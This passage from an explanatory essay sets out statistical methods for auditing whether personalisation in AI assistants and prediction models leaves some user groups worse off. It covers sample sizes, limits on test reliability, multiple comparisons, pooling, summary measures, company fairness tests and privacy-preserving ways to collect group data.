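Their paper describes a test for harm but states the hypotheses for a test for gain. Anyone who used those hypotheses as written would mistake evidence that a group had gained for evidence that it had been harmed. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* presents a test for gain and advises reversing it to check whether an existing model harms a group.

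Failing to find harm doesn't show that a group is safe. Suppose personalisation lowers a group's success rate from 50% to 45%, and an audit compares 100 members who have it with 100 who don't. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so an observed difference must be about 14 points or more to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only about 11% of such audits would observe a loss that large, and they would estimate it at nearly three times its true size. The rest would find no significant harm.

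If an audit observed exactly the true loss of 5 points, its 95% interval would run from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 9. To claim that a group is safe, the evaluator has to choose the largest tolerable loss and show that the interval contains no loss that large. If the true effect of personalisation is zero, ruling out a 5-point loss takes about as many people as detecting one.

### A worked sample size

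The usual formula for the number of people in each arm of a comparison is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the group's success rates without and with personalisation. The value of z₁ depends on how often the evaluator will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the probability of detecting a real difference of the given size, and is 0.84 for 80%. For a fall from 50% to 45%:

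n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

A one-sided test, which looks only for harm, needs about 1,230 members of the affected group. If the group makes up 5% of users and the evaluator samples users at random, each arm needs about 31,000 people.

| Fall in success rate | Group members per arm | Users per arm, if the group is 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 20% | 36 | 720 |
| 50% to 40% | 385 | 7,700 |
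| 50% to 45% | 1,560 | 31,000 |
| 50% to 48% | 9,800 | 196,000 |
| 50% to 49% | 39,000 | 785,000 |

Even a modest audit would detect the loss in the first row, which comes from the example of 800 and 200 users. Losses of one or two points, like some of those in the accuracy experiments, are too small for most studies of real people to detect. Tests with invented users can detect them more easily, because the researchers only have to ask more questions.

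### Asking the same people with and without personalisation

People differ in how hard their requests are, and comparing two separate sets of people adds those differences to the noise. An evaluator can avoid this by running the same requests both ways for each person, as CITP did. People whose result is the same in both conditions then contribute almost no noise. If c is the share of people whose result changes in either direction, and L is the net loss, the number of people required is:

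n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (c − L²) / L²

Suppose 10% of the group succeed only without personalisation and 5% succeed only with it. The net loss is again 5 points, c is 15%, and the audit needs about 460 people, compared with 3,120 in two separate arms. If the group makes up 5% of users, finding 460 members by random sampling takes about 9,300 users.

If each person's two results were no more related than results from two different people, c would be 50% and the audit would need 1,560 people. That would still halve the number of people needed, but not the number of answers.

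Chat assistants also vary from one answer to the next, which raises c even if personalisation has no effect. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but an audit still needs enough people because true gains differ between group members. If those gains have a standard deviation of 20 points, the audit needs about 126 people to detect an average loss of 5 points, however many questions each person asks.

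The method works well for measuring answer quality, because an assistant can answer the same request twice. It works less well for measuring learning or business results, since a student, for example, can learn a lesson for the first time only once.

### How combined attributes empty the groups

Some losses appear only for combinations of attributes, as they did for less educated foreign users of Claude 3 Opus. Checking combinations soon requires many more users, because the numbers of categories multiply. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups, three levels of education, and native or non-native English make 240 groups. An audit with 62,000 users could detect a 5-point loss in one group that makes up 5% of users, but across 240 groups it would average only about 130 people per group in each arm.

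The smallest groups would have far fewer users than the average group. Suppose 10% of users are non-native speakers, 5% belong to the smallest ethnic group, 15% are in the oldest age band, 20% have the least education and half are women. If these attributes are independent, about five of the 62,000 users are women with all four other characteristics. Wang, Wu and colleagues' test profiles had ten attributes, which would define 1,024 groups even if each attribute had only two possible values.

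### When no test can be reliable

Better statistical methods can't fully make up for having data on too few people. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that below a certain amount of data, every possible test is unreliable in the worst case. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* later tightened and extended their result.

Suppose that either personalisation changes no group's average result, or it costs one unknown group ε. An evaluator has to decide which is true. The error of a test is the average of two probabilities, that of a false alarm and that of missing a real loss, so guessing has an error of 50%. With d groups of m people each, and results that are simply right or wrong, the worst-case error of any test is at least:

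½ × (1 − √[(1 + ε²)^m − 1] / (2√d))

This limit falls as the number of people per group grows. For a given group size, it rises with the number of groups, because the loss could be in any of them. Adding an attribute to a fixed dataset raises the limit in both ways, since it creates more groups and leaves fewer people in each.

The formula describes an extreme case in which personalisation changes every person's result, for better or worse. If personalisation changes only a share c of the results, the general theorem in the same paper implies that ε² in the formula becomes ε²/c. The table applies both versions to 50,000 people and a loss of one percentage point.

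| Two-valued attributes | Groups | People per group | Minimum error if every result changes | Minimum error if 10% of results change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 12,500 | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 6,250 | 42% | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | 3,125 | 46% | 21% |
| 5 | 32 | 1,562 | 48% | 41% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 48 | 50% | 50% |

A minimum error of 0% means only that the theorem sets no limit, so a real test may still do badly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues concluded from their looser bound that a test with 50,000 people can use at most three two-valued attributes when looking for a one-point effect. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that each group should have more members than there are groups. This is only a bare requirement, since eight groups of 6,250 people each meet it easily but can still have a minimum error of 42%.

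Even data on all 8 billion people would not be enough to show whether a group is harmed if the group is defined by a very detailed profile. For a one-point effect, the formula's minimum error rises from about 6% with 16 attributes to 49% with 17.

*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* applies the theory to a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will stay longer than three days. Adding age and race raised accuracy by 0.26 percentage points over 13,337 test patients. Accuracy rose for white patients in both age groups, but fell by 0.26 points for non-white patients over 45 and by 2.16 points for younger non-white patients. The researchers had set 0.2 points as the smallest effect that mattered, and any test for an effect of that size would have a worst-case error of more than 40%. With these group sizes, the formula gives a worst-case error of about 49%, or about 45% if only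 a tenth of the predictions changed between right and wrong.

The observed loss for younger non-white patients was ten times that threshold, so a test for a larger loss might still have worked. The loss amounts to 15 additional errors among the group's 696 members. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 33 predictions had become wrong and 18 had become right, but it could easily account for the difference if 58 had become wrong and 43 right.

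Finer measurements reduce the amount of data needed. When the same researchers predicted the length of stay in days, the minimum error fell below 5%, and all four groups gained. In theory, keeping the minimum error at or below 25% for a one-point effect in eight groups requires at least 22,000 people per group if every right-or-wrong result changes. It requires about 220 if the outcome is a score and individual gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten points. Evaluators of an assistant can produce such scores by averaging results over many requests from each person.

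### How many individuals lose?

Counting how many members of a group do worse is harder than measuring the group's average gain, even with unlimited data. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that an ordinary experiment can't determine the share of individuals harmed, except in special cases. A person is harmed if they would have succeeded without the change and failed with it, but the experiment shows only one of those two outcomes for each person.

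In the example of 1,000 users, 50% succeed without personalisation and 60% succeed with it. Let h be the percentage of users it harms. The two success rates determine everything else:

| | Succeed with it | Fail with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed without it | 50 − h | h | 50 |
| Fail without it | 10 + h | 40 − h | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

No entry can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 40. At one extreme, personalisation helps 10% of users and harms nobody. At the other, it helps 50% and harms 40%. An experiment would produce the same two success rates in both cases. In general, if p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with personalisation:

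max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Results for each group narrow the range. Among the 800 users whose success rate rises from 50% to 70%, the share harmed is between 0% and 30%. Among the 200 whose rate falls from 50% to 20%, it is between 30% and 50%. Weighting by group size gives:

minimum: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6%

maximum: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34%

Separate results for the two groups therefore prove that personalisation harms at least 60 of the 1,000 users, which the overall rates could not show. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the group of 800, which gained 20 points overall but may include up to 240 users who are worse off. Giving the other 200 users the generic model would remove their group's loss, but personalisation could still harm anywhere from 0% to 24% of all users.

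Kallus found the same effect in data from a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. The overall results were compatible with no harm to anyone, but once the analysis included participants' characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed rose above zero. So the switch would have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work, though the analysis can't identify them.

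An evaluator can largely avoid this problem when measuring answer quality by running the same request with and without personalisation and comparing the results for each person. If answers vary by chance, the evaluator has to repeat the request to tell whether personalisation made a user's answers worse or the difference was random. The problem remains for exam marks, profits and other outcomes that happen only once.

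### False alarms from searching many groups

An evaluator who tests enough groups will find apparent harm even where there is none. Suppose personalisation has no effect on any of 20 separate groups, and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one significant result is 64%, and the chance of at least one significant result that looks like harm is 40%. With 240 such groups, the evaluator should expect about six false reports of harm.

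Testing for envy adds many more comparisons. The six groups in the sleep apnoea data require six comparisons with the generic model and 30 with the predictions for other groups. At the 10% significance level that Suriyakumar and colleagues use, 36 uncorrected tests would produce between three and four false alarms on average if all the true differences were zero.

The simplest protection is to name the groups before seeing the results, as Otis and colleagues did in Kenya. Evaluators can then apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 groups, the level becomes 0.25%, and z₁ rises from 1.96 to 3.02. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% with the same power takes about 2,970 group members per arm, nearly twice as many as before. If evaluators apply the correction without recruiting more people, the chance of detecting the loss drops from 80%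 to 41%. In an audit for harm, missing a real loss may be worse than a false alarm, which a second test can correct.

Some groups only become apparent in the data. An evaluator can look for them in one half of the sample and test them in the other, but the result may depend on how the sample is split. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, randomly split the data from a trial of depression treatments 100 times. A simple split-sample test found a significant benefit from personalising treatment in 8% of the splits, while their own method, which combines many splits, found no reliable benefit. In job-training data to which they had added a benefit, the simple test missed it in 11% of splits. Their method tests whether personalisation helps on average, so it can't show that every group is safe, but combining many splits could also make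 a search for harmed groups more stable.

### Partial pooling

Correcting for multiple tests changes which results count as significant, but leaves the estimates as they were. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, points out that separate estimates for small groups tend to exaggerate the differences between them. Partial pooling addresses this by moving each estimate towards the average, and moving noisy estimates furthest:

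pooled gain = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × average gain, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true gains across groups, which the evaluator estimates from all the data, and s is the standard error of the group's own estimate. Suppose the average gain is 5 points, τ is 4 points, and two groups each show a loss of 12 points. The first has 100 people per arm, so s is about 7, w is about 0.25, and the pooled estimate is a gain of roughly 1 point. The second has 2,000 people per arm, and its pooled estimate is still a loss of nearly 10 points.

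Pooling makes false alarms less likely, but it can hide a real loss. If a few small groups lose heavily while all the others gain, the method will treat their losses largely as noise. In the example, the small group's estimate has become positive, but there is still about a 40% probability that the group lost. Evaluators should therefore report that probability and the original estimate alongside the pooled one. In the health study, a group can influence who receives an intervention only if there is a high probability that its benefit exceeds a set threshold. Under such a rule, the small group would not get personalisation.

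Pooling is most useful when many combinations have little data. *DEPART* (2026) uses a model of this kind to compare language models across languages, where many pairs of language and benchmark have only one result. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) borrows from small area estimation, which statisticians developed for surveys that are large overall but reach few people in some areas. It needs only an estimate for each group and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty, so an evaluator could use it without modelling individual users.

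### Sampling more from hard groups

Evaluators can also oversample small groups. Suppose four groups make up 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of users. A random sample needs about 31,000 people per arm to include 1,560 from the smallest group, and about 19,000 will come from the largest. Recruiting 1,560 from each group takes only 6,240 per arm. The evaluator then has to weight each group by its true share of users when calculating the overall average.

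A further step is to collect more data from the groups whose ratings a model predicts badly. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* tests this on ratings of how polite or offensive a text is. A language model rates every text, people rate some of them, and the method uses the differences to correct the model's average for each group. It starts with a random set of human ratings and uses them to predict whose ratings the model gets most wrong, based on demographic details. It then collects more ratings from those people and weights them so that the extra sampling doesn't distort the result.

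With a budget of 200 human ratings, the method took an average of 12.2 politeness ratings from people aged 50 and over, the group whose ratings GPT-5.2 predicted worst, compared with 9.2 under random sampling. The average error for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points, but the average error across all three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1. For offensiveness, the older group's error fell by only 0.4 points, while the average error rose by more than two points. An evaluator looking for a hidden loss might accept that trade-off for politeness, but it looks poor for offensiveness.

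The study estimated how groups rate texts, not how much they gain from personalisation, although the same sampling could work for ratings of personalised answers. In simulations, targeting beat random sampling only when people rated at least a fifth of the items, because the method first needs data to learn where the model fails. It can also oversample a group whose members simply disagree with one another. The researchers left combinations of attributes for later work, because they would need larger budgets and some would include too few people to learn from.

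## What evaluation would reveal hidden losses?

An evaluation with plenty of data can still miss a group's loss if it has no baseline or if it reduces the results to a single number that the loss barely affects. Evaluators can avoid most of these mistakes by settling a few questions before collecting data.

### A procedure, step by step

Imagine an assistant that advises people on welfare benefits. Its developer wants to add memory and needs to know whether any group of users would get worse advice.

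1. State the outcome that matters to users. Here, an answer succeeds if it names every benefit the person can claim and none that they can't. User ratings are easier to collect, but someone who never hears about a benefit may be perfectly satisfied with the answer.
2. Fix the non-personalised baseline. The developer uses the same product with memory switched off, and sends each request several times in each condition to separate the effect of memory from chance.
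3. Name the groups. Besides age and language, the developer includes groups that have a particular reason to lose, such as carers, whose stored memories may describe the people they ask for.
4. Set the largest tolerable loss, here 3 percentage points.
5. Measure every group with and without memory.
6. Report each group's result in both conditions, its gain, and the uncertainty of that gain.
7. Decide by a rule written down beforehand. Memory stays on for a group if the whole 95% interval is better than a 3-point loss, and goes off if the whole interval is worse.

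The results might look like this:

| Group | Gain from memory | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | +6 points | +5 to +7 | Keep memory on |
| Non-native speakers | −1 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Keep it on, and publish the loss |
| Carers asking for someone else | −8 | −11 to −5 | Turn it off |
| Users over 75 | +1 | −6 to +8 | Undecided |

The rule also has to cover cases where the data are inconclusive. For advice about benefits, the developer might leave memory off for the over-75s until more data come in, but for recipes it might leave memory on.

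No finite audit could confirm that a group meets a tolerance of zero, even if that tolerance sounds fairer, because the interval would nearly always include some loss even when memory made no difference to the group. The developer has to judge how much loss to accept, given what is at stake, before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could pick a tolerance of 12 points, and the system would pass for carers.

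### Seven summary measures

A table of every group's results is hard to compare across dozens of models, so researchers usually condense it. These are the common measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average over users | Mean result, with every user counting equally | A large loss in a small group |
| Macro average | Mean of the group results, with every group counting equally | A loss that another group's gain offsets |
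| Worst-group result | The lowest group result | A loss in any group that stays above the lowest |
| Worst-group gain | The smallest change from the baseline | A group that does badly both before and after |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation of users' results, divided by their mean | Whether anyone got worse |
| Gini coefficient | Average difference between two randomly chosen users, divided by twice the mean | Whether anyone got worse |
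| Slope | Rise in accuracy as a user's preferences become more common, from a fitted straight line | Losses that affect common and rare tastes alike |

The coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient are both zero when everyone has the same result. They stay the same if every user's result falls by 10%.

An invented example shows how much the measures' results can conflict. An assistant has 1,000 users in three groups with different tastes, and everyone within a group has the same success rate. The developer is choosing between three personalised versions. The slope calculation defines how common a taste is as the share of users who have it.

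| | Baseline | "Levelling" | "All gain" | "Majority first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 700 users | 60% | 68% | 66% | 76% |
| Group B, 200 users | 50% | 62% | 51% | 40% |
| Group C, 100 users | 80% | 70% | 86% | 70% |
| Average over users | 60.0% | 67.0% | 65.0% | 68.2% |
| Macro average | 63.3% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Worst-group result | 50% | 62% | 51% | 40% |
| Worst-group gain | – | −10 points | +1 | −10 |
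| Gap between best and worst | 30 points | 8 | 35 | 36 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.208 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.065 | 0.089 |
| Slope | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

"Majority first" has the highest average, although two of the three groups lose 10 points. The drop in the macro average is a warning sign, but it doesn't show which groups lost.

"Levelling" leaves group C, previously the best served, worse off, but only the worst-group gain reveals this. The other measures look excellent, as both averages rise, the worst-group result improves by 12 points, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 8. Group C's decline accounts for 10 of the 22 points by which the gap narrows.

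"All gain" is the only one of the three versions that leaves no group worse off, but it has the lowest average. Its coefficient of variation and Gini coefficient are both higher than at the baseline, so a developer who judged fairness by equality alone would reject it.

The slope is close to zero at the baseline even though the groups are 30 points apart. The rarest taste is the best served and the second rarest the worst served, so a straight line doesn't capture the difference.

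The same conflicts occur in real results. Zhao and colleagues, whose experiments with majority and minority tastes are described earlier, calculated the coefficient of variation, the Gini coefficient and the slope for each method. On the DSP dataset, giving minority users more weight in training improved all three measures compared with the unweighted personalised model, P-RLHF. The slope fell from 0.24 to 0.17, the lowest of any method. But majority accuracy fell by two points, and average accuracy overall fell from 77.1% to 75.8%.

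On Personal-LLM, the slope was even more misleading. When VPL replaced the pooled model, minority accuracy fell by six points and majority accuracy by one, but the slope also fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74, which suggests a fairer result. Zhao and colleagues advise reading accuracy and fairness measures together, because a fairness measure can improve when a method makes results worse.

A hidden loss is a drop from a group's baseline, and of these measures, only the worst-group gain shows it directly. An evaluator with room for three numbers could report the average gain, the worst-group gain and the worst-group result. The full table should still be available, since the smallest of many noisy estimates will often be negative by chance.

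### When the average and the macro average match

*P-GenRM*, the personalised reward model from Alibaba, offers a real case in which two averages agree. As mentioned earlier, its accuracy on PRISM was almost the same over all samples (65.32%) as when each group counted equally (65.21%). With K groups, the difference between the two figures is:

overall accuracy − macro accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share − 1/K) × group's accuracy

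The gap between overall accuracy and the macro average is zero when accuracy has no linear relationship with group size. The close match is therefore good evidence that the model wasn't systematically more accurate for large groups. The pooled reward model, which doesn't personalise, seems to have been more accurate for them. Its larger version, with 70 billion parameters, scored 63.4% overall but only 60.6% on the macro average.

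The match does not show how any single group fared. Accuracy ranged from 58% in the worst group to 75% in the best. Much of that range could be due to chance, because the standard error for a group of the median size, 105 samples, is almost 5 points, while the standard deviation across groups was only 4. The groups may all have the same true accuracy, but a small group could also have lost several points without standing out.

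The match also doesn't show whether any group lost from personalisation, because the paper gives group-by-group results only for the personalised model. That model's macro average is 4.6 points higher than the larger pooled model's, so groups gained on average, but some could still have lost.

The groups also need to be defined carefully. The model describes what the user seems to want in each conversation, and software sorts these descriptions into 50 clusters. The same person can be in one cluster when asking about music and another when discussing ethics, so a group of people who lose in every conversation might be spread across many clusters.

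### What benchmarks and developers publish

Zhao and colleagues write that research on personalised reward models mostly aims for high average accuracy and rarely checks how accuracy is distributed across users. Dong and colleagues are an exception, since they report results for each user as well as the average.

Their analysis also shows that a benchmark may contain no minority users, so a method could pass a fairness test on it without being tested on anyone with unusual preferences. They count a user as a minority if the majority vote matches fewer than half of the user's choices. By this rule, only one of their three datasets has any minority users. The annotators of the Reddit summaries agree with the vote too often to count. In P-SOUPS, whose simulated users were designed to have opposing tastes, users disagree about every pair of answers, but the vote still matches each user's choices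 51–59% of the time.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) varied the user's name while keeping the request the same. It used GPT-4o to look for harmful stereotypes across millions of real requests, so that no researcher had to read private chats. Such stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. Answer quality, including accuracy, did not differ between names associated with different sexes or ethnic groups.

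Equal quality across names rules out the kind of gap the researchers tested for, but knowing the name could still have made answers slightly worse for everybody. OpenAI also acknowledged that information other than names probably affects the answers. GPT-4o's judgements matched human ones more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes, but less often for racial ones, so the results on race are less certain. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the study's charts as showing that ChatGPT's memory could increase gender bias.

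OpenAI said it would make the method part of its standard tests, and a version appears in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a safety report on models released in mid-2026. The user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates the differences between the answers for harmful stereotypes. The test uses more than 600 prompts that OpenAI chose because they were about ten times as likely as ordinary requests to produce such stereotypes, so the company divides the score by ten to estimate the rate in normal use.

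This test measures stereotypes rather than the quality of the help. The user's name appears in the conversation instead of coming from memory. The test compares men with women and has no version with an anonymous user.

In an August 2026 update, OpenAI added its first dedicated tests for users under 18. These are useful for measuring the model against safety standards for teenagers, but they don't measure whether personalisation helps or harms them. A 2026 system card from Anthropic covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests what a model assumes about people described in a question. None of these tests compares how well the model serves each group of users with memory on and off. The companies may run such comparisons internally, but outsiders can't check them.

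### Measuring inequality in live tests

Companies already run experiments that could reveal some of these losses. In an A/B test, a company gives a new feature to randomly chosen users and usually compares their average results with those of users who don't have it. In *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues at LinkedIn proposed also comparing how unequal results were within each set of users, and reported applying their method to thousands of the company's experiments.

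They used the Atkinson index, which economists developed to measure income inequality. If x is each user's result and ε sets how much weight the worst-off users get, then:

A = 1 − [mean of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / mean of x

When the inequality-aversion parameter ε is 1, the Atkinson index equals 1 − (geometric mean / ordinary mean). Suppose every user gets 10 useful answers a week without a feature, but with it half get 18 and half get 4. The mean rises from 10 to 11, while the geometric mean falls from 10 to √(18 × 4), or about 8.5, so the index rises from 0 to 0.23. By this standard, the feature has made things worse, because the result is only as good as if everyone got 8.5 useful answers a week.

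The index needs no information about who the users are, so a company that doesn't record race or health can use it. But it can't identify who lost. Suppose half the users go from 6 useful answers to 14, and the other half go from 14 to 6, losing more than half of theirs. The two arms of the test would have identical distributions, so the mean, the Atkinson index, the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation would all be the same in both.

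In the example of the three versions, the Atkinson index with ε = 1 also ranks "levelling" as the most equal and "majority first" as the least. The index is best used as a warning. A sharp rise in inequality gives the company a reason to look for a losing group, but if inequality stays the same or falls, the company still has to compare groups with the baseline.

### Looking for groups nobody named

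An evaluator can only list groups that come to mind, and the losers may have something else in common. If each user's requests have run with and without personalisation, the individual gains set a limit on how badly any group can have done. For any group that makes up at least a share p of users:

group gain ≥ average gain of the share p of users who gained least

The reason is simple. No set of 100 people can have a lower average than the 100 people with the lowest gains.

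Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users lose 40 points, 100 lose 10 points and 850 gain 12. The average gain is 7.2 points, but the 100 users who do worst lose an average of 25. No group of 100 or more users, however it is defined, can have a larger average loss than that. If the evaluator were willing to tolerate an average loss of 25 points, they could stop searching for groups of that size.

Random variation makes the limit too pessimistic. If personalisation had no effect on anyone but each person's measured gain varied by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points, the worst tenth would appear to lose 35 points on average. Testing more requests per person reduces this error. With enough users, a system that passes despite the noise should also pass without it.

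When the limit is too low, the evaluator has to check whether the people with the lowest gains have anything in common. One way is to fit a decision tree, a model that repeatedly splits users by whichever recorded feature best separates large gains from small ones. The features can include language, the number of stored memories or how often someone asks on another person's behalf. The tree might show that users with more than 200 memories lose 9 points. The evaluator then has to check whether the same loss appears among such users whose data wasn't used to fit the tree.

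Evaluators can also group people by their tastes. Dong and colleagues' rule identifies people who usually disagree with the majority, whatever their age or background, but it requires many people to judge the same answers. This is easy to arrange in a study but rare in ordinary use, where each person sees only their own conversation. Clusters like those of P-GenRM need only a few past choices from each user, but they group people by what the model has inferred about them. Users whose preferences the model infers wrongly may end up in the wrong cluster, and they are among the most likely to lose from personalisation.

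### When demographic data are off limits

Many companies can't freely record users' ethnicity or health. In the European Union, data protection law forbids processing this information unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Users may also dislike being asked for it, especially if the product stores their answers.

Evaluators can guess people's group from a name or postcode instead of asking them, but wrong guesses can make a group's loss look smaller than it is. Suppose a group loses 10 points and everyone else gains 5. If 30% of the people assigned to the group don't belong to it, its measured loss is only 5.5 points. Wrong guesses about sensitive attributes can also harm people directly.

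A company can recruit volunteers who state their group only for the audit, as the Princeton researchers did with political party and demographics. An independent organisation could hold those answers and give the company only group averages, so the assistant never has access to individual answers. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and people with the most to hide may be least willing to take part.

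Evaluators could also use randomised response, a survey technique that protects each person's answer. Everyone privately tosses a coin. On heads, they say truthfully whether they belong to the group. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. A "yes" then reveals little about any individual, but the evaluator knows that 75% of members and 25% of non-members will say it.

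If the group makes up 20% of users, about 43% of those who say "yes" belong to it, compared with 8% of those who say "no". With the same true effects as before, the average gain would be:

for "yes": 0.43 × (−10) + 0.57 × 5 ≈ −1.4 points

for "no": 0.08 × (−10) + 0.92 × 5 ≈ +3.8 points

The evaluator can calculate the loss of 10 and the gain of 5 from these two averages, but the estimates are less precise than if people were asked outright. Estimating the difference between the two groups equally well takes about six times as many people.

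### After a loss comes to light

The quickest response is to withhold personalisation from the group that loses. In the example of the three versions, "majority first" would then leave group A at 76% and groups B and C at their baselines of 50% and 80%. The average would be 71.2%, higher than under any of the three original versions, and no group would be worse off than before. But group B would still be at 50%, whereas "levelling" would have raised it to 62%. The best version for preventing losses can therefore differ from the best one for helping the worst-served group.

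The drawback of withholding a feature by group is that the company decides for people and may have to classify them to do so. Participatory personalisation, the opt-in approach described earlier, shows users their expected gain and then lets them decide. In the simplest design, they share everything or nothing. In others, they can share only some details, or decide about one detail at a time. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* tested these systems on medical predictions.

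In the benefits assistant, the memory setting could include a note that memory improves the advice for people who ask about themselves and worsens it for people who ask on behalf of someone else. A carer could then switch it off without telling the company why. But some carers may gain from memory even though carers as a group lose, so the note could mislead them. People also often leave settings as they find them, so if memory is on by default, many carers will keep getting worse advice.

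Retraining can remove the cause of the loss, for example by giving the group more weight or by training a specialist model for it and merging the two, as PAFO does. The new model's effects are unknown for everyone, including the groups that used to gain, so the developer has to measure every group again. Reusing the same test users is risky, because the developer has adjusted the model until it did well on them.

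### The cost and the intrusion

This testing is expensive. An audit of the benefits assistant with four groups of 500 people, ten requests each and one answer in each of two conditions would produce 40,000 answers. At three minutes per answer, checking them would take an expert 2,000 hours, or about a year. The company would also have to ask people for personal details to check whether it was using such information fairly.

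Developers can reduce the cost by testing in stages. They can first use invented users to identify cheaply which groups might lose, then have a model grade most of the answers once experts have checked its accuracy for each group, and focus the expensive audit with real accounts on the groups still in doubt. Large companies already run A/B tests, so breaking down the outcomes they already record by language or length of use adds little expense. Developers can also test more thoroughly for uses such as benefits advice, where a wrong answer can cost someone months of income, than for recipes, where poor personalisation does little harm.

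The objection about cost is stronger for small companies. A shop that adds a chatbot built on someone else's model may have too few users and staff to run an audit. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes companies that provide AI systems from those that deploy them in products, such as Klarna, whose customer assistant uses OpenAI's models. It argues for duties to disclose information and evaluate fairness. It would be sensible for the provider to test its own memory feature once and publish the results by group, so that each deployer has to test only what it adds. The provider's results may not apply, however, if the deployer's users or instructions are very different.

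An audit that collects group data can be less intrusive than an assistant with memory, which may already store details about a person's health, family and money. The audit can ask for much less, with consent, and delete the data afterwards. Refusing to collect group data protects people from misuse of that data, but it does not stop the assistant from treating them differently because of what it has stored or inferred. The case for collecting the data is weakest for very small groups, because finding enough members may require asking a great many people, and publishing their results could identify them. For those users, a clear way to turn personalisation off may be more useful than a measurement.
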